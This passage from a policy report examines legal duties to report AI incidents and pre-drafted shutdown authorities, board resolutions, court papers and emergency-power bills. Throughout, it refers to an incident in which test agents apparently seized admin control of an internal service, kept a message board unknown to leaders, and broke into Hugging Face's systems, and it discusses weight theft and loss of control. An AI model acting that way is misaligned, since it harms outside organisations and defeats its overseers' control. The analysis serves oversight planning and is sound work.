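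The Act also requires that the breach led to one of the harms it lists. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, which might count as serious harm to property. If the agents accessed Europeans' personal data, the Commission could argue that the breach infringed data-protection duties, which protect a fundamental right. Both arguments are plausible but uncertain. OpenAI could also argue that the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, although this argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in Europe.

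The code of practice is clearer. Its signatories promise an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for the other listed harms. It expressly mentions cyberattacks and the copying of weights out of a developer's systems, including by the model itself. The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI's report would have been due on July 25. OpenAI could object that the code only sets deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition, but that is a weak position for a company that volunteered to follow the code. However, the Commission couldn't yet impose fines in July.

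### Notices that other laws require

A company may still have to report an incident under older laws even if no AI law covers it. Data-breach laws apply if someone takes personal information, such as email addresses with their passwords. In California and New York, a company generally has 30 days to tell affected residents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives it 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

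These duties fall mainly on the company that held the data. After the July breach, Hugging Face would have had to work out whose information the agents had seen, even though OpenAI had many of the records that would show this. A developer whose agents break into another company should therefore include a list of the files the agents opened in its first notice to that company.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and then aimed for May 2026. No final rule appears to be in force yet, and the duty doesn't begin until one is. The proposed rule would probably cover a large AI developer. It would probably also cover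 a theft of the developer's weights, because reportable incidents include a substantial loss of confidentiality. The federal rule could therefore require a report of the Friday theft when neither state's AI law does.

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires companies listed on an American stock exchange to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They can't unreasonably delay that decision. For Google's parent, Alphabet, or for Meta, the loss of its best model's weights could well be material. It is less clear whether the rule covers a break-in by a company's own agent into another organization's systems, because the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information. The July agents had also taken control of an internal OpenAI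 service, so a listed company in OpenAI's position would have had to consider that as well.

### When a deadline collides with an investigation

Most of these reports are confidential, so filing one shouldn't warn the thief, but a public disclosure could. Suppose the FBI has traced the Friday thief to an apartment and wants a week to find the other copies. A listed developer that decides on Saturday that the theft is material must disclose it publicly by Thursday.

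The SEC rule lets a company delay disclosure for up to 30 days if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a further 60. AT&T used this provision in 2024. It learned on April 19 that someone claimed to have stolen customers' call records, and the Justice Department approved delays in May and June. AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12, twelve weeks after learning of the claim.

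A company requests the delay through the FBI. The FBI wants the request as soon as the company decides that an incident is material, and warns that it will refuse late requests. The request must explain why public disclosure would be dangerous, so a company facing an incident at night or on a weekend needs to reach a lawyer who already knows the form. If the request fails, the company can still omit technical details from its disclosure that would hamper its response.

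State data-breach laws let police ask a company to postpone notices that would impede an investigation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar provision, though their reports go to officials and aren't public.

Short deadlines can also produce wrong reports. On July 16, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but not by whom. California and New York both allow a developer to amend its report as it learns more, and the European code expects updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The first report can therefore be brief, as long as staff separate what they know from what they suspect. Engineers shouldn't have to stop containing an attack to write the report.

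### Preparing the reports in advance

A developer can do most of the legal work beforehand by listing each report with its trigger and deadline. This matrix does so for the Friday theft, assuming that the developer is listed, nobody has been hurt, and the copied folder also held some customers' passwords.

| Report | Does the theft trigger it? | Date to plan for | Could it alert the thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
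| California and New York AI offices | No, unless someone is injured | None yet | No |
| European AI Office, under the code | Probably | Wednesday | No |
| European data-protection authority | Yes, if Europeans are at risk | Monday, 6 p.m. | No, but affected people may need a warning too |
| CISA | Probably, once a final rule is in force | Monday, 6 p.m. | No |
| SEC filing | Yes, if material | Thursday, if the company decides on Saturday | Yes |
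| Customers in California and New York | Yes, for the passwords | 30 days after discovery | Yes |

Someone has to update the matrix during an incident. If an attacker uses the stolen model against a hospital and a patient dies, the top row changes from "no" to "yes" and New York's 72-hour reporting period begins. Voluntary reports to CAISI and the NSA can also go in the matrix, marked as optional.

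The developer can also draft the notices. California and New York require the same four pieces of information, so one form can serve both. The form should let the developer say that it isn't sure whether an event qualifies, since it might prefer to report an event like the Hugging Face breach as a precaution. A precautionary report carries a small risk of disclosure. Both states keep "a report of a critical safety incident" out of their public records, but a journalist could argue that this doesn't protect a report about some other event. The developer should therefore explain why the event may qualify and leave out anything it can't risk making public.

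One person, such as the duty lawyer, should decide which reports to send, with a named deputy as backup. If the security team concludes on Friday that an incident is reportable and the policy team disagrees until Monday, New York could reasonably count the deadline from Friday. Avoiding a decision doesn't gain the company time, because New York's deadline also runs from when the company learns the relevant facts. National Law Review recommends recording when staff learned those facts, who assessed them and when that person decided. For the SEC filing, the lawyer will usually need senior executives to judge whether the theft is material, so the plan should include a way to convene them at a weekend.

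National Law Review also suggests using a simulated incident to check whether staff recognize a possible trigger and reach the right person quickly. The Hugging Face breach would be a good scenario because participants would have to debate how to interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" under a deadline. The company could then write down its interpretation before a real incident.

### Should developers have to report more?

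Arnold and Llerena argue that the thresholds are too high. Officials will hear about 50 deaths without a report, but they need reports to learn about the events that precede such harm. They also need reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer, so it makes little sense to require companies to establish that before they have to file. Arnold and Llerena would make weight theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected signs of dangerous abilities and security failures. They say that covering more events would add little work for companies because the existing reports are so short.

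The July breach supports the case for early reporting. On July 5, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the service its test agents used. If OpenAI had been required to report that finding within 72 hours, New York would have received the report by July 8, at least three days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face. A state office probably couldn't have prevented the breach in that time. But a duty to report might have brought the finding to OpenAI's senior leaders, who didn't know about the agents' message board.

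A lower threshold could also overwhelm a small office with reports of minor events, or discourage companies from looking for problems. If a duty begins only when a risk assessment finds something, a company can avoid it by testing less. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this problem, and propose minimum standards for the assessments as well as anonymous or combined reports. They would also let most incidents wait for periodic reports, so that only the most severe require rapid notice. New York could try some of this without a new law, since the RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements. In California, the yearly review of SB 53's definitions covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not which incidents, so the legislature would probably have to broaden the definition of an incident itself.

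Companies can reasonably argue that they already report to too many places. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Illinois adds its own AI law at the start of 2027, with the same definition of a critical safety incident. A proposed federal regime for national-security incidents would add a 24-hour report. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to drop its disclosure rule, partly because early publicity can help attackers.

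This supports combining reports, which doesn't require keeping the thresholds high. Developers could report more kinds of incident with less paperwork if one short form went to every agency entitled to it. California and New York have started by allowing their offices to accept a federal standard in place of their own, if it is at least substantially equivalent. The federal practices of October 2026 probably don't qualify, because reporting under them is voluntary. If a suitable standard appears, a developer in California could follow it alone, but New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time.

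The agencies could also share the reports they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that already exists for financial regulators. Both state laws already let officials send incident reports to other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena want reports to reach federal agencies too, since a state office has little expertise in national security. They also point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement. Wider sharing would expose sensitive details about a developer's weaknesses to more people, so a common form should leave out working passwords and instructions for repeating the attack.

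## Authorities drafted in advance, by companies and by governments

Officials who receive a quick report still need the power to act on it. That power comes from documents such as contracts, board resolutions and statutes, most of which lawyers can draft before a crisis. Without them, people improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export rules against two Anthropic models.

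### What a developer can draft itself

A developer's lawyers can start drafting five kinds of document on their own, but only the board resolution takes effect without an outsider's agreement.

| Document | Obstacle it removes | Who signs | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution on shutdown | Nobody who is awake may stop a profitable model | The directors vote and the company secretary certifies the text | After a year, or when a named officer leaves |
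| Customer suspension clause | Notice periods and guaranteed service | The developer and each business customer; consumers accept standard terms | With the contract |
| Consent agreement with a cloud company | The host's night staff don't know who is asking or whether they may help | An officer of each company | With the hosting contract, or after a year if there is none |
| Draft court papers | Lawyers spend hours writing before a judge can read anything | Nobody until the day, then a lawyer and the witnesses | When the facts change, so lawyers should check them quarterly |
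| Agency contacts and secrecy agreement | Staff don't know whom to call or what they may say | A company officer and an agency official with authority to sign | On a stated date, though phone numbers go out of date sooner |

A chief executive can usually order a shutdown already, so the resolution matters most when the chief executive is unreachable or disagrees. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a board can act only at a meeting or with the written consent of every director, so one director who can't be reached overnight can block written consent. Delaware also lets boards adopt emergency bylaws that allow whichever directors attend a meeting during a catastrophe to act for the whole board. A standing resolution is simpler because the directors don't have to act during the incident.

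The suspension clause takes longer to put in place. Suppose a developer has 900 business customers on three-year contracts, with a third of them up for renewal each year. If it adds the clause only at renewal, 600 customers will still lack it after a year. The developer should begin with the customers that could do the most damage, and may have to offer them a discount to amend their contracts early.

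A developer needs consent agreements with the cloud companies that run its models and with those a thief might use to store a copy. Each agreement should specify how the host will verify a caller's identity, what the host will do (disconnect the server and save the disk), and who pays if the developer is wrong. The host's staff should do this work, because the host's permission might not entitle the developer to enter a server that a customer rents and also controls access to. The host may also have to change its customer terms before it can promise a quick disconnection.

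The court papers are a complaint, a request for a restraining order, a proposed order for the judge to sign, and witness declarations. Federal law lets a witness sign a declaration under penalty of perjury without a notary, but nobody can honestly sign one about a theft that hasn't happened. The lawyers can therefore draft a background declaration and a separate incident declaration. In the background declaration, an engineer explains what model weights are, how the company protects them and why nobody can undo a leak, so it needs only a final check after a theft. The incident declaration has blanks for the time, the file's hash and the server's address. Courts usually also require the company to post security for the other side's losses, so its finance team should arrange a bond in advance.

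An agreement with one agency doesn't bind another, so the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with NIST's AI centre in August 2024 don't control what the FBI does with details about a stolen file. A secrecy agreement also can't override the Freedom of Information Act. A developer can get more protection from a 2002 law on critical-infrastructure information, which exempts properly marked voluntary submissions to the Department of Homeland Security from disclosure under the Act and limits their use in civil lawsuits. The law probably covers some of what a frontier developer would send, but the company should ask what qualifies before an emergency.

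### A specimen delegation

In this illustrative resolution, the company and its officers are invented. The Board authorizes Maria Ortiz, Chief Security Officer, to act, or David Lin, Head of Infrastructure, if she misses two calls within ten minutes. The officer may act on a reasonable belief that a company model has entered an outside system without permission, that someone is copying model weights out of the company, or that keeping a model in service is likely to contribute to death or serious injury. The officer may stop any training, testing or customer service that uses the model, and may instruct cloud companies to do the same. The officer may do so whatever the cost in revenue, and no employee, including the Chief Executive, may delay or reverse the decision. The officer may not delete weights or evidence, enter anyone else's computer, or restart the model. The company will not penalize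 the officer for acting in good faith, and will pay the cost of defending the decision as far as the law allows. The officer will notify every director within four hours, and the Board will vote within 72 hours on whether to continue the shutdown, which stays in force until the vote. The resolution expires on September 30, 2027, and an officer loses this authority on leaving the post.

Clause 1 lets a cloud company or an engineer check within minutes who is in charge. Clause 2 requires only a reasonable belief, because proof may take days. An engineer can check the log for an outside login or a large file transfer, but the danger to life is a matter of judgment, so the officer should write down the reasons for that judgment. Clause 3 works on a cloud company's platform only if the company has already agreed to obey.

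Clause 4 is the hardest to get a board to approve. If the model earns $50 million a day, a needless three-day shutdown costs $150 million, and directors may worry that shareholders will sue. Courts generally don't second-guess a decision that a board made in good faith and with adequate information, so the minutes should record why the directors accepted that cost. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom to accept it than most companies because both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

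Clause 5 keeps a frightened officer from destroying evidence or breaking the law. Clause 6 deals with the officer's fear of being fired or sued. Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's legal costs if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the action was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests.

Under clause 7, the model stays off if the directors can't meet. In the earlier 2 a.m. example, the duty engineer's eight-hour restriction lapses unless someone renews it. That makes sense for a junior employee acting alone, but a senior officer's shutdown after a theft or break-in should not end simply because directors were travelling. Clause 8 requires the board to reread the document every year, and it may find, for example, that David Lin has moved to another company.

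### Secret orders and a published model law

US presidents since Dwight Eisenhower have kept emergency orders ready to sign, called Presidential Emergency Action Documents. Officials drafted the first ones in case a nuclear attack stopped the government from working normally, and later administrations extended them to other emergencies. The government classifies them as secret. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reconstructed part of their contents in *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), using about 500 pages that a presidential library released while withholding another 6,000.

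Early versions of the documents allowed the president to censor the news, detain "dangerous persons" and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. The documents can be short. A list of withheld papers from the George W. Bush Library (2022) includes a two-page draft executive order and a three-page draft.

At least one document puts into effect a wartime provision of the Communications Act that lets the president shut down or take over facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The Brennan Center warns that a president might apply the provision to the internet. A president could try to use it in an AI emergency, but only by claiming a threat of war. Cutting off a network to stop one model would also disconnect everyone else who relies on that network.

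The number of documents rose from 48 to 56 under George W. Bush. According to the Brennan Center, no president had used one and none had leaked as of 2022. Hersh, in *The Secret 'Doomsday Book' That Enables Trump's Abuses of Power*, claims that President Trump has relied on them since 2025, but no public document appears to confirm this. The Brennan Center has found no evidence that the relevant congressional committees ever saw them. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in 2020 to bring them under congressional oversight, but it has not become law.

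*What Are PEADs and Why They Aren't Scary*, on the Mississippi Law Journal's site, defends the documents as good planning. Drafting orders in peacetime is sensible, but keeping them secret removes much of the benefit, because lawyers outside the executive branch can't point out that an order exceeds the president's power. Having the text ready doesn't make an order lawful, as President Truman's steel seizure showed. According to a 2008 memo, the Justice Department was rewriting one of the old drafts because of a recent Supreme Court decision.

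After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, lawyers at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities drafted the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act for the CDC, as a text for state legislatures to copy. They published one version in October and, after criticism, a revised one in December. The revised act lets a governor declare an emergency when a health threat has one of the listed kinds of cause, such as bioterrorism or a new infectious agent, and is highly likely to cause widespread serious harm. The governor may then close buildings, take over medical supplies and order quarantines.

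A declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it by majority vote. Officials can quarantine someone immediately if delay would be dangerous, but they must go to court within ten days, and the court must then hold a hearing within five days. Civil-liberties groups still thought the act gave governors too much power.

By mid-2006, the act's drafters counted 38 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had passed provisions taken from it or closely related to it. It succeeded partly because legislatures could pick the parts they wanted. The act's most detailed rules are about quarantining particular people, so they did not match the response to COVID-19 in 2020, when governors mostly restricted whole populations. Several legislatures later cut their governors' emergency powers, and in 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to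 adopt, approved a new model act on public-health emergencies.

### The three-phase incident regime

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US law with three phases. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help a programmer without security training attack the power grid. If it then found a customer getting that kind of help to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the power stayed on.

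The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, through a phone line staffed day and night or a short form. If necessary, the agency would then coordinate containment with companies and other parts of government. Ortega bases the deadline on rules in other dangerous fields. US nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and genetic-engineering laboratories must report an organism's escape from containment within 24 hours.

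Once the danger has passed, the agency could demand logs, documents and access to the model to find the cause. It could also order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. In Ortega's example, someone uses a new jailbreak to write deceptive emails to electricity grid employees. The developer reports this six hours after discovering it. The agency warns the grid's operators and gives the attacker's network addresses to law enforcement. Twenty days later, it starts investigating the jailbreak and eventually turns it into a test that developers must run before releasing a model.

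This definition covers near-misses that the California and New York laws leave out. But because developers have to report only what contradicts their claims, they have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests letting the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The definition also covers only models in public use, so it would probably have excluded OpenAI's July tests, though Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

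Ortega is less specific about legal power during an emergency. The proposed agency would have binding powers to investigate and order repairs afterwards, but for containment it would mostly coordinate others and rely on emergency powers in existing law. One of the paper's precedents is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. The FAA already had legal control of the airspace and staff who could direct every aircraft in it. If a developer refused to turn off a model, Ortega's proposed agency would still have to find a statute that allowed it to force a shutdown.

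### Off-the-shelf agreements and China's emergency plan

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that governments may agree on serious AI rules only after a crisis and should have drafts ready beforehand. Its main precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials and their partners had a full draft years before enough governments were willing to sign.

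Chatham House sets three conditions for such drafts: governments must settle the main obligations and wording in advance, the text must come in separate parts so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis, and existing bodies must be ready to enforce it. Countries could agree on the text early and leave harder questions, such as enforcement and who bears the costs, until they bring it into force.

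The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a ready draft can speed up a treaty, but it still took more than two years to enter into force after adoption. That would be far too slow for responding to an escaped AI agent. Chatham House therefore also wants each government to prepare powers it can use once defined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and contact other governments. Courts would set limits on these powers, and the government would have to be open about how it used them.

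China has come closest to fitting AI into an existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the response to every emergency into four phases: preparing, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding.

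In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide that applies the same phases to generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of user prompts and model outputs. The guide covers how companies should prepare, but the government's powers come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. That law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval.

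Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules still mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and state in advance what they will do if a model has them. Regulators have acted quickly on smaller risks. In early 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments, central regulators restricted its use at government agencies and state-owned enterprises. China's computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data.

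### Bills for a power to shut down AI systems

In a column for The Progressive, a student asks lawmakers to keep crisis legislation "on the shelf" and to give the government advance authority to shut down a dangerous AI system immediately. The Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would provide such authority. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build a way to shut down their own models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

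In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause, published in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Ministers could intervene if a system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. TechRound reports that 11 MPs and ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, backed the amendment.

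The clause would only let ministers create the power through later regulations, so they would not have it if an emergency came first. The power would also do little about a model that British customers access on servers in the United States.

By late August the bill was in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, which suggests that they had not settled on Sobel's version.

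British ministers may already have a broader power. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations to prevent serious harm to people or national security, if the need is urgent and existing law might not be enough. These regulations lapse within 30 days, and sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers appear never to have used this power, so nobody knows how a court would view using it to order an AI model turned off.

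### Does drafting early work?

Britain's experience in 2020 supports the argument that drafting a law in advance makes it faster to pass, but it also shows that such a law can still be poorly suited to the crisis and hard to use. Officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic and adapted it for COVID-19, and Parliament passed it as the Coronavirus Act in six days. But the government made its main lockdown rules under a 1984 public-health law, and police struggled to apply the new act. In May 2020, prosecutors in England and Wales reviewed the first 44 charges under the act and found that all of them were wrong.

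Menon (2026) argues in *Clarity Before Crisis*, a law student's essay on financial emergencies, that legal authority should be clear before a crisis. The Federal Reserve may lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances", a phrase the law doesn't define. In 2008 it lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG and took a 79.9 percent stake, and courts later disagreed about whether it had the authority to take the stake. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Menon worries that officials will now hesitate in an emergency for fear that a court will later undo their actions.

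The essay responds to Samer Saffarini, who welcomes stricter review because it should stop agencies from "crying wolf". Both effects seem plausible for AI. An official who wants to suspend a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk" can't know how a judge will interpret the phrase unless the law defines it. The Supreme Court's 6–3 ruling against emergency tariffs (Holland & Knight, 2026) adds to that uncertainty.

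Menon proposes that Congress state in advance which facts trigger a power, what officials may do with it and what they must disclose. One of the essay's models is the Stafford Act, which lists hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters. The example is awkward because the list omits pandemics, so in March 2020 President Trump had to rely on the Act's more general definition of an emergency.

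For AI, this suggests a trigger that specifies the harm but not its cause. For example, officials might have to show that a model is likely to kill people or disable critical infrastructure, and that its developer can't or won't stop it. A judge could check both points, and Congress wouldn't have to predict every kind of attack.

Critics also fear that presidents will stretch emergency powers or never give them up. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urges Congress to begin limiting these powers. The Defense Production Act, which Menon also praises for its precise conditions, shows why careful wording may not be enough to prevent abuse. Business Today's *Energy security move* reports that President Trump invoked the Act in October 2026 to support oil drilling, refining and pipelines during a surge in fuel prices. Environmental groups objected to using a national-defence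 law for fossil fuels. The president had explained in writing why the nation needed the measure, but he was also the one who decided whether that need was real.

An expiry date has the same weakness if the person who holds the power can renew it. The emergency that President Bush declared after the September 11 attacks was still in force more than 20 years later, because presidents can extend it a year at a time. Expiry works better when someone else must approve the extension. In Wisconsin, a governor's emergency ends after 60 days unless the legislature extends it. Governor Tony Evers kept declaring new emergencies over COVID-19, and in 2021 the state's supreme court ruled that he couldn't. But legislatures can become careless too. Menon cites research finding that Congress made most of the temporary parts of the Patriot Act permanent.

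Courts are too slow to approve a shutdown that has to happen within minutes, but they can review it soon afterwards. A statute could let a shutdown order take effect at once and require the government to give a judge its evidence within three days. If the order also expired after ten days unless the judge extended it, a developer that received a mistaken order would lose no more than ten days of service without a judge's approval. Judges may still accept the government's account of a technical danger, since *Loper Bright* concerns what a law means and not whether a model is dangerous. Review would therefore be better at stopping obvious abuse than honest mistakes.

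Publishing the power in advance lets critics find mistakes, as they did with the health act between October and December 2001. The government can keep contact lists and technical instructions secret without hiding the law itself. An attacker who reads the law might try to stay just below the trigger, but could also learn what the trigger is from the debate over any bill in Congress.

None of these safeguards helps if the power doesn't suit the crisis. A shutdown order could have stopped OpenAI's July agents because they ran on OpenAI's computers, but it would do nothing about stolen weights on a foreign server. Shutting down a whole data centre to stop one model might also cut off a hospital that keeps its records there. Officials who have only a shutdown order ready may be tempted to use it anyway, so they should also draft narrower orders, such as ones to preserve evidence, disconnect a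 single server, or turn off a model's tools while leaving the model running.
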